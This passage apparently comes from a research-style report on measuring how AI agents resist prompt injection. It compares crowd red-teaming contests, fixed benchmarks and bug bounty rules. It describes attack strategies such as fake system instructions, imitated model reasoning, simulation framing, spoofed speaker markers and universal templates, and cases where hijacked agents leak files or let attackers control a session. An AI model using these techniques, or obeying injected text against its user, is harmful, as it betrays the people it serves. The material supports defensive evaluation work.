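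Coverage can only rise as a contest continues, because one lucky attempt is enough to mark a scenario as broken for good. A coverage figure of 35% therefore means little without the number of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) fixes that number in advance and reports the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the first k adaptive attempts, with k set to 150 in one measure. A contest can't easily do this, because entrants choose how to divide their time among scenarios.

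The rates by agent type, with every model combined, were as follows.

| Type of agent | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls tools | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Operates a computer | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Writes code | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The order differed between models. Opus 4.5 was weakest when it operated a computer (1.1%, against 0.6% when it called tools). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 16.2% on computer use. Without those scenarios, it would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

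The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the attempts were not independent. The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, and many of those were variations on a text that the same person had just tried. There were also only eight computer-use scenarios, so one unusually easy scenario could change the computer-use success rate a good deal.

### Newer models

For newer models, developers and journalists quote figures from Gray Swan's benchmarks rather than its live contests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results in which attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported on a public tracker that Gray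 Swan had just launched. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the contest rates, because they measure success over several tries and the attacks are not simply whatever an entrant typed. Still, Google had the most vulnerable model in late 2025 and the least vulnerable one a year later, so the 2025 rankings don't show which developer's model to choose now.

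### Can the contest rank models?

Because entrants divided their effort unevenly, a model's ASR depends on who attacked it and when, as well as on the model. The hardest model's rate will rise if the best entrants spend their time on it, and fall if beginners give up after three tries each. The organisers of the spring challenge warn that o3's late arrival may have inflated its rate of 2.50%. In the later contest, GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave and so faced fewer scenarios.

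A single discovery can also change a model's result. The number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when entrants found templates that worked in many scenarios. Both models would have looked safer if nobody had found those templates, or if the entrants who found them had preferred to attack other models.

The organisers still think the order of the models is real, for several reasons. It stayed largely the same throughout the contest, and the models with the highest rates had not attracted more attackers than the others. Breaks jumped for several models somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably when entrants found something effective and reused it, but every model except GPT-5.1 received enough attempts to pass that range. The organisers also replayed one set of successful attacks on all the models, which removes the differences in effort. The Claude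 models again came out best, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last.

These success rates are good evidence for sorting models into broad groups, but much weaker evidence for ranking models with similar rates. It seems safe to say that Opus 4.5 was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was 17 times as high. But only about 60 of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded (0.5%), and one persistent entrant with a good attack template could have added a dozen more.

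Total breaks are no use for ranking, because they depend on how long people keep trying. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that breaks came at a roughly constant rate to the end, with no sign of a plateau. A contest twice as long would probably have produced about twice as many. (This doesn't mean that entrants kept finding new weaknesses, since reusing an old template also counts.)

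### From one attempt to a thousand

Dziemian also argues that 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Over that many inputs, a small chance adds up quickly.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that it is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

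1 - (1 - p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the attacker has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. After a thousand attempts, that chance is 99.3%.

Neither assumption holds. The 0.5% is an average over very different scenarios, and in 24 of the 37, nobody broke Opus 4.5. Suppose, as an extreme case, that those 24 are impossible to break and that entrants spread their attempts evenly across all 37. The success rate in the other 13 must then be about 1.4%. An attacker who faces one scenario, picked at random, would have a 27% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts and a 35% chance within a thousand. The average rate is unchanged, but the thousand-attempt figure is far below 99.3% because more attempts don't help in a scenario that can't be broken.

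Attackers also differ in skill, and they learn. Once someone finds a working text, their chance on the next attempt is well above 0.5%, because a text that has broken a Claude or GPT model once works on it again at least half the time. Someone without a good idea may fail a thousand times in a row. If an entrant learns from the agent's responses, they may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the formula's estimate would then be too low.

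Measured success rates over repeated tries have been lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of especially strong attacks, in which one try succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten tries 33.6% and a hundred tries 63%. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier quotes 3.1% for one try and 20.0% for 15 tries, while the formula predicts 38% for 15. Such gaps would arise if some scenarios were much harder than others.

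It is also unclear what n should be for a real mailbox, since most of the thousands of inputs an agent reads are ordinary mail, and few of the hostile ones come from people as knowledgeable as contest entrants. The organisers regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. If ten emails in a thousand are attacks, and each is as likely to succeed as the average contest attempt, the formula gives about 5% instead of 99.3%.

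## What crowds find that fixed test sets miss

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported perhaps the most direct comparison between a crowd and a fixed test. In the contest, more than 500 people tried to hijack agents in simulated workplaces. Together they succeeded in every scenario, while a standard attack from a popular benchmark succeeded in none.

### Five hundred people and one template

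The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools for jobs such as sending mail, booking travel and posting in a team chat. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's task. The user might ask who is coming to a meeting, while the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. AgentDojo includes its own attacks, which developers can replay against any model. This comparison used one of them, a template with a slot for the attacker's request.

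The contest had 40 challenges, ten models, five defences and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants submitted text, which the harness placed where the agent would read it. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, then see whether a program had judged the attack successful. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. For each defence, the organisers picked one pair of tasks and ran it with and without the defence.

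Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside content, so that an attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads. Entrants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

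These counts probably include many versions of the same attack. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the shortest one on each challenge won $200. Entrants therefore had good reason to shorten a working attack and submit it again.

The counts also follow a looser rule than the contest did. To score, an entrant had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so an entrant earned nothing if the agent emailed the stranger but didn't list the guests. In the main part of the paper, Nasr and colleagues count every attack that achieved the attacker's task, because that was all their automated attackers had to do. Some of the 265 and 178 attacks may have left the user without an answer, which a real user would probably have noticed.

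The detailed results give the share of submissions that succeeded with each defence off and on.

| Model | Spotlighting off | Spotlighting on | Sandwiching off | Sandwiching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 10.7% | 21.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% |
| Command A Reasoning | 20.5% | 32.8% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% | 14.3% | 7.8% |
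| GPT-5 Mini (medium reasoning) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini (low reasoning) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With Spotlighting on, attacks succeeded more often against four of the six models. The defence itself probably didn't cause this. Entrants may have beaten the undefended version first and then reused what they had learned. The choice of model mattered much more than either defence.

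A defence called MELON did better. It runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. With MELON on, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, though entrants still got past the defence 69 times.

These results don't quite fit the claim that people succeeded everywhere, because a few combinations have a success rate of 0.0%. One is GPT-5 behind a filter from Protect AI. Either successes there were rarer than one in 2,000 submissions and were rounded down to zero, or the agent did what the attacker wanted but failed at the user's task, so the attack counted only under the looser rule.

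The template scored zero here, but on a broader sample of 80 AgentDojo scenarios it hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time with no defence and 28% of the time with Spotlighting. It never hijacked GPT-5 Mini. A developer who relied on the template would have learned that Gemini was vulnerable but had no warning about GPT-5 Mini, which some entrants hijacked. A fixed set with hundreds of varied attacks would presumably have done better than a single template.

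### The January 2025 experiment

CAISI had shown much the same thing in January 2025 without a crowd. It attacked an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from Workspace, AgentDojo's simulated office, and tested them on Workspace tasks they had set aside. Using separate tasks was important because an attack tailored to one request may fail on another. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments (travel, team chat and banking), which the team hadn't written them for.

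The staff also found harms that the benchmark didn't cover. They added tasks in which an attacker tries to make the agent run a program from an unknown website, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user is meeting. These attacks often worked.

AgentDojo normally tries each attack once. CAISI took five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been far higher than 80%, so some tasks were presumably much harder than others.

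Staff wrote the attacks, though CAISI doesn't say how many, and the improvement over the fixed test was at least as large as any in the contests. In both the experiment and the contests, people could see an attack fail and write a better one.

### Old tricks in new wording

Most of the attacks people wrote in 2025 belong to familiar types. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes several that succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to attack in the spring challenge, in a scenario where a 14-year-old tries to buy a gun.

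One of the most common attacks was the false system instruction, text that poses as a message from the developer. Some entrants added a single exception to the agent's rules, and others replaced the rules entirely. Variants of this attack worked on every model and in every scenario. Other entrants imitated the model's reasoning so that the model would treat the request as already considered and approved. In a third type of attack, entrants claimed that the session had restarted or that the user's details had changed, which made the old restrictions seem out of date. In the late-2025 contest, entrants also succeeded by presenting the whole situation as a simulation and the planted text as its controls.

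*LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's mail-assistant contest, covers a main phase that ended in early February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The top teams used techniques that were not very new. They often imitated the hidden markers that separate one speaker from another in a model's input, and they also switched languages and disguised characters.

Different attacks worked on different models. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, would follow direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini worked only when the text seemed to belong to the user's task. Some teams wrote subject lines that made the assistant more likely to retrieve their email. This attacks the harness as much as the model, so a test that gives the text directly to the model would miss it.

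Dziemian and colleagues tried to map the full range of strategies in the late-2025 contest, which had far too many texts for people to sort by hand. A language model tagged each text with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 tags. The researchers converted each tag's description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and used a program to sort the descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups. A language model named and summarized each group from ten examples. Another model reduced the groups to a short list, which the researchers inspected and revised until 27 strategies remained.

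They then went back and labelled every attempt with these strategies, about four per attempt. A selection of the results follows.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3.7% |
| False system instructions | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Invented justification | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Redefined words | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

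Imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies, but not by much, as 24 of them had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Most attempts combine several strategies, so it's hard to tell which one made an attempt succeed. Entrants who imitate the model's reasoning may also be more experienced than those who use emotional appeals. One person who tries the same strategy a thousand times can shift its average, and Dziemian and colleagues say they found no clear remedy for this.

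A developer could build a fixed test by writing an example of each of the 27 strategies, but even with the best strategy, about 96 of every 100 attempts failed. The test may therefore lack the wording that works on a given model in a given scenario, which people usually find only after trying many that don't.

The strategies that worked best against one type of agent mostly differed from those that worked best against another. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the top three for each type, and only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared in more than one ranking. They attribute this to the attackers' different goals. An attacker usually wants a coding agent to run a command or change a file, a mail assistant to make a particular tool call, and a computer-use agent to click a particular button. A test set built from attacks on mail assistants may therefore be a weak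 test of a coding agent.

Imitated reasoning was among the top three strategies against GPT, Claude and open models alike. False markers worked comparatively well on GPT and Claude, while the open models had different weaknesses. Most of the models had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how well imitated reasoning would work on a model that is reasoning itself.

### One template, 21 scenarios

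Some attacks needed hardly any change from one scenario to the next. To find these universal attacks, Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of the 2,679 successful attacks in their benchmark and linked any two that were very similar. Five of the resulting groups covered at least three scenarios.

| Kind of template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with false controls | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
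| Formal document that replaces the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Formatted list of overriding rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| False ethical settings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary text followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The largest group is the set of 63 near-copies that the organisers' duplicate check missed. Each is a successful use of the same template, with small changes to suit the scenario, so together they don't cover all 189 combinations of the table's nine models and 21 scenarios. Even so, the entrant had found a weakness shared by models from several developers. CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit something common to how models learn to follow instructions.

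The spring challenge also produced universal attacks. With one template, an entrant only had to insert a harmful request and send a single message. The template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. These are old models, and none was hard to break at the time.

Universal attacks are valuable to a developer because fixing one weakness may protect many products. They are also easy to add to a fixed test once somebody has found them. But they were a small part of what the late-2025 crowd produced: the five groups contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the benchmark. This may understate their share, because the benchmark included at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which limited the number of copies of a template, and the comparison would miss the same idea in quite different words. Still, *Security Challenges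 in AI Agent Deployment* also describes most of the spring attacks as closely tailored to one model and one scenario.

### A large crowd or a few exceptional people

Each of the four templates that covered the most scenarios came from a single person. If the person behind the simulated-environment template had missed the three-week contest, the organisers might never have learned that one text could be adapted to half their scenarios. This raises the question of whether a contest needs a crowd or only the few people who would have done well anyway.

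In the late-2025 contest, the 50 busiest entrants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successful attacks. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a similar pattern among teams. Of the 163 that registered, 35 broke at least one defence, though some of the rest may have come only to build defences.

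Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. The figures suggest that persistence mattered at least as much as skill. The 50 busiest entrants can't have had a larger share of the successes than of the attempts, so they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else. On these figures alone, they stood out only for making more attempts, though they may have spent more of their time on the hardest models, where even experts fail most of the time.

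In *Agent Red-Teaming*, a post on Gray Swan's website, Croft interviews an entrant who tied for first place in the spring challenge with 924 breaks. In one scenario, his usual approach worked on every model except the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. He spent several hours rewording it without success and nearly gave up. Then he started over with a different approach and had a working attack in ten minutes. A fixed test with only his first approach would have recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet as safe in that scenario.

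There is also evidence that more attackers find more weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues examined 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence from their contest. The crowd as a whole broke all 29, but the best of the three people who attempted every one broke only 75%. Those three didn't spend equal effort on each combination, so someone who worked through the list methodically might have come closer to 100%.

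The last row of the table of templates shows that more entrants don't always bring more variety. Nine people submitted nearly the same attack, and it worked in only three scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues think that entrants may have written similar templates because they all knew the same published techniques. If so, another hundred entrants who knew those techniques would mostly have added repeats.

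This suggests that a few dozen people could have found most of what these contests found, but no organiser could have named them in advance. An open contest is a fairly cheap way to find them, because most of the prize money goes to people who succeed, and those who give up after an evening cost almost nothing. Occasional entrants may also break a few targets that the regulars miss, as the 29 combinations suggest.

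### Crowds and internal teams

These studies don't show that a developer should trust a crowd over its own staff, because none of them had a crowd and a well-funded internal team attack the same agents with the same information and a similar budget. Nasr and colleagues compared a crowd with a template, CAISI compared a small team with the attacks that came with a benchmark, and Dziemian and colleagues compared models with one another.

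The January 2025 experiment is, if anything, evidence for using a small expert team, whose members raised the success rate from 11% to 81% without a prize fund. But no crowd attacked the same model on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether a contest would have produced a higher or lower rate.

HackAPrompt entrants quickly solved nine challenges that the organisers had believed robust. This shows that the organisers misjudged their own work, but not that outsiders are better at finding flaws. The organisers might have found the same flaws if they had spent a few weeks attacking the challenges for money.

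Staff have the advantage of knowing how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues point out that the people who propose a defence are often the best placed to find its weaknesses, and advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand. They also recommend that AI companies give human attackers full details of any defences, which the entrants in their contest didn't have. An internal team can have those details from the start, along with the model's hidden reasoning and the logs of earlier attacks. A company running a public contest would have to decide how much of this to share with strangers.

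The case for a crowd rests mainly on outsiders' motivation to keep attacking and the variety of their ideas. Both advantages are plausible, but these studies measured neither. Automated attackers also complicate the choice. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that one did much better than human red-teamers on held-out tasks, but cautions that this doesn't make it better in general.

A fair trial would give a crowd and an internal team the same agents, information about the defences and budget. Judges who didn't know where each attack came from would then count the successful attacks and the distinct weaknesses each side had found. Some developers could already run a rougher version, because the organisers of the late-2025 contest gave participating developers the attacks on their own models. A developer could check how many of those attacks its staff had already found, or how many its existing tests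 would have caught. None seems to have published the result of such a check.

The two groups also overlap. Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners to attack models and design scenarios since the competition platform opened, according to Croft. One of them, the entrant who needed ten minutes for his second approach, works as a red-team engineer at Gray Swan and also in application security at the games company Blizzard.

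## How bug bounties collect attacks on live agent products

Bug bounty hunters can attack a live agent product by any route open to a stranger. For example, a hunter who noticed that a mail agent also reads the titles of calendar invitations could earn money for the discovery, while a contest entrant would have no way to submit it. The hunter has to show that the attack works in the live product, causes harm and is covered by the company's rules.

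OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It accepts reports of misuse and harm that wouldn't count as ordinary security flaws, while reports of ordinary flaws go to the company's older Security Bug Bounty. The rules determine which attacks reach the company's staff, and therefore what anyone can learn from the reports.

### An invitation from a stranger

Suppose a bug bounty hunter opens two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The hunter uses the attacker's account to send the victim a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. The hunter then uses the victim's account to ask the agent to plan the week, and the agent emails a tax file to the attacker.

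The hunter then checks this against OpenAI's list of accepted issues. The first item is third-party text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, making it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. It covers OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent (which operates a computer for its user) and similar products. The leaked tax file fits this description. If the agent had caused a kind of harm not on the list, the hunter would have to show that the harm was plausible and material.

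The published list doesn't require the agent to hide what it did, so OpenAI's bounty can collect attacks in which the agent's actions are visible. The late-2025 contest mostly left these attacks out.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the victim must be one of the hunter's own test accounts, and the testing must not put real accounts at risk. This restriction seems unavoidable, but a test account may hold a dozen messages and no history, while a real one holds years of mail, shared folders and perhaps an employer's permissions. The hunter also acts as both attacker and victim, and so knows exactly what the victim will ask the agent to do. A report can therefore show that a hijacking is possible, but not how often a real user would make the request that triggers it, or whether that user would notice a strange confirmation screen and press "no".

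OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. This keeps the collection focused on harm to users, but the bounty can't show how well a model refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI pays for some of that evidence in private campaigns, which researchers have to apply to join.

ITPro also reports that a flaw must have clear steps to fix or reduce it, because OpenAI says it can't reward requests for general product improvements. This rule probably also excludes weaknesses in the model that have no discrete fix. In the calendar example, nobody has such a fix for the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. The hunter would do better to report that the agent sends attachments to strangers without asking, since a confirmation step would deal with that. Over time, the accepted reports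 will cover missing confirmation steps more than the model's underlying weaknesses.

### At least half the time

To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. A malicious invitation that works 1% of the time on average would not qualify, but if an attacker sent it to 100,000 people whose agents read it, about 1,000 of them would lose a file. An attack that works 80% of the time but depends on the details of one person's calendar would qualify, although it threatens only that person.

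The 50% rule may exclude fewer attacks than the low success rates in contests suggest. Those rates include many texts that never worked, and most of the texts that had broken a Claude or GPT model once would have met the rule. However, a live product adds filters and confirmation steps that can lower an attack's success rate, and a careful developer would want to know about an attack that gets past all of them even occasionally.

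One practical reason for a threshold is that engineers have to find out whether their fix worked. If an attack normally succeeds half the time, the chance of it failing ten times in a row after a useless fix is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). If it normally succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of a hundred failures in a row after a useless fix is 37% (0.99^100), and engineers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that chance down to 5%. Running that many tries is tedious if each one means resetting a mailbox, although a company can automate much of it.

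OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tries used to measure the 50%, and luck affects the result more when there are few tries. If staff run an attack ten times and accept it when at least five tries succeed, an attack with a true success rate of 40% still passes 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% fails 17% of the time. The product can also change between the hunter's last test and the company's first. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a flaw to work on the latest, fully patched version. That is easy to check for installed software with a version number, but an agent's developer may adjust a filter or replace the model on its servers without telling anyone, so a hunter who found a real flaw may be unable to reproduce it days later.

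A company could keep its threshold for full payment and still collect reports of attacks that succeed too rarely to meet it, perhaps by offering a small reward or public credit. Those reports would be most useful for actions that can't be undone, where even a 1% success rate is too high.

### When two reports describe the same flaw

OpenAI's safety and security teams share the work of triaging reports and can move a report between the two bounties. ITPro reports that Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, hosts the programme.

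Staff also have to decide whether they have seen the flaw before. In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promises credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability, if the report leads it to change its code or configuration. For ordinary software, the meaning of "unique" is usually clear enough, because two reports that lead to the same faulty line of code describe one bug.

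It's harder to say when two hijackings are the same. Suppose a second hunter also hides text in a calendar invitation, but disguises it as a message from the developer and makes the agent delete files. The second report is a duplicate if the flaw is that the agent trusts invitation titles, but new if the flaw is that the disguise works or that the agent deletes files without asking. A company that groups reports by route will accept far fewer flaws than one that groups them by wording or harm, so outsiders can't compare two companies by counting the reports each has paid for.

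Microsoft also tells hunters that it typically won't pay for known vulnerabilities, or for whole categories of flaw that it is already working to fix broadly. These exclusions save money and reduce repetition, but they also skew the paid reports towards new problems. Those reports may therefore omit an old attack that still works on customers.

### What a hijacked agent is worth

SecurityWeek reported at launch that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500. A few days later, Quinn found on Bugcrowd's page that the program had rewarded two reports, at an average of $500. OpenAI's security bounty had by then rewarded 417 reports, with an average payment of about $591 over the previous three months.

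In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional flaw up to $100,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Bonuses multiply the base payment. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* calculates the payment for a flaw that lets someone read other users' messages.

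| Step | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional flaw | | $100,000 |
| Recently launched feature | 1.30 | $130,000 |
| High-quality report | 1.15 | $149,500 |
| Highest loyalty level | 1.15 | $171,925 |

The same article says that before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

The announced increase applies to the security bounty, and Help Net Security reports no change to the safety bounty. If the safety bounty is still capped at $7,500, a hunter who makes an agent hand over one user's files can earn at most a fraction of the top reward for an exceptional server flaw. The gap is partly reasonable, since a server flaw may expose every user at once. But it gives hunters who can do both kinds of work a strong reason to look at the servers first. It also gives them a reason to report a hijacking as an access-control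 failure whenever the facts allow, because the security bounty covers cases where users reach data beyond their permissions.

Jailbreaks can also pay better than hijackings. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward in its Bio Bounty Program to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the model's refusals across a set of questions about biological weapons. That is more than six times the maximum reward for a hijacking, perhaps simply because the worst outcome would be much worse.

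The multipliers will shape the reports too. The 30% bonus for new features should draw hunters to connectors and agent functions soon after launch, when the company knows least about them. The loyalty bonus favours people who have reported before, and does nothing to attract the newcomer with one good idea. (The report-quality bonus is the one most likely to help the staff who do the triage. OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could use it.)

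### What other companies count

Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the program's scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections among Google's examples of bugs that qualify. In one, planted text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

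The two accounts are compatible if Google treats the injection as a method and pays for the result. A hunter would then be paid for using a sentence in a web page to make Gemini open a door, but not for merely getting Gemini to obey the sentence. The calendar attack would presumably qualify because the tax file leaves the account.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) of Google ask people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button instead of the bounty programme. The button records the user's context and the model version, which the safety teams need for diagnosis and long-term training. This division is sensible, though feedback reports earn no bounty. Google had by then paid more than $430,000 in bounties for AI-related issues, a total that covers far more than hijacked agents. The usual maximum is $20,000, rising to $30,000 for outstanding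 reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Microsoft's rules for Copilot, its consumer assistant, also depend on who is affected. They normally exclude prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and attempts to make Copilot reveal its hidden instructions. These exclusions rule out most direct prompt injection. The rules cover Copilot in the browser, on phones, in Windows, and in WhatsApp and Telegram.

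Payment depends on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report.

| Type of flaw in Copilot | Critical flaw, best report | Critical flaw, weakest report |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $2,000 |

"Inference manipulation" means influencing what the model produces in response to a request, and seems to be the closest label for a plain hijacking. When a report fits several types, Microsoft pays only the highest award. Hunters therefore earn the most by extending the attack from the model into ordinary software, for example by using a hijacked assistant to run code. This encourages them to find out how far an attack can go, but a hunter who stops at the hijacking earns much less for what may be the harder discovery.

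Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, reads a company's Outlook mail, Teams chats and SharePoint files, so it comes closest to the case of a mail assistant that reads an attacker's messages. Its 2026 bounty ran from 17 February to 18 March and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Microsoft says that reports outside a particular bounty may still earn a reward under its standard policy, so a flaw found in April might still have qualified.

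The rules of that event exclude flaws in agents that a customer has built with an insecure design. Microsoft can hardly pay for every mistake its customers make, but many businesses will be using agents that non-specialist staff built quickly. Those businesses have to find such flaws themselves, and few are likely to offer their own bounties.

In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of its Claude models, according to Quinn. The bounty did not cover hijacked agents.

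| Bounty | What it takes for a hijacking to count | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety | Third-party text causes harm or a leak at least half the time | $7,500 |
| Google AI | The hijacked agent does harm or leaks data | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |
| Microsoft Copilot | The attack affects the security of somebody other than the attacker | $30,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The bounty paid for universal jailbreaks | $25,000 |

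The three bounties that cover hijacking pay for prompt injection only when it leads to harm. This helps developers who are building a test suite, because each paid report should include a route into the product and a consequence. But researchers may not report an injection that takes control of the agent and is then stopped by another safeguard. If a later update removes that safeguard, the attack will work.

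### A flaw that needed the whole product

One documented case shows that testers can find weaknesses in a product that they would not find in a simulated scenario. The testers were staff at CAISI, the US government centre that ran the 2025 hijacking experiment, rather than bounty hunters. They attacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025, after OpenAI had widened its partnership with CAISI to cover the end-to-end security of its products.

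The testers found two security vulnerabilities in the software around the model. At first these looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but the testers got past those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

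The danger came from combining the two software vulnerabilities with an agent that followed a stranger's instructions. Someone testing only the software might have filed the vulnerabilities as minor, while a tester who looked only at the model would have seen the agent follow the instructions but not that this could lead to control of the machine. A contest can't test this combination if it supplies a prepared conversation and lets entrants insert text in only one place.

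The logins also made the harm worse. On the imitation websites in the late-2025 contest, an attacker could make the agent click the wrong button but could not take over an account outside the contest. Someone using a real agent to book a flight may be logged in to an airline, a mailbox and a bank in the same session. What an attacker can reach depends on what those logins permit, which varies by user.

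Connectors, the links between an agent and outside services, add more routes for attack. In the calendar example, the attack starts in one service and the file leaves through another, though either service may be harmless on its own. Default settings determine how many people are exposed. If the calendar automatically accepts invitations from strangers and the agent sends attachments without asking, every customer who kept the defaults is vulnerable. If either setting is off by default, the same attack may threaten only a few customers. A simulated scenario also has defaults, but the organisers chose them, so testing it can't show that the vendor's defaults are unsafe.

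The case also shows why such findings are hard to turn into a score. The figure of about half applies to one chain of flaws in one version of one product, and it was out of date within about a day. CAISI's staff were also experts working with the company's cooperation, so an ordinary bounty hunter might not have found the same chain.

### When software writes the reports

Every bounty relies on staff to read the reports. Language models have made plausible-looking reports very easy to write, but someone at the company still has to check each one.

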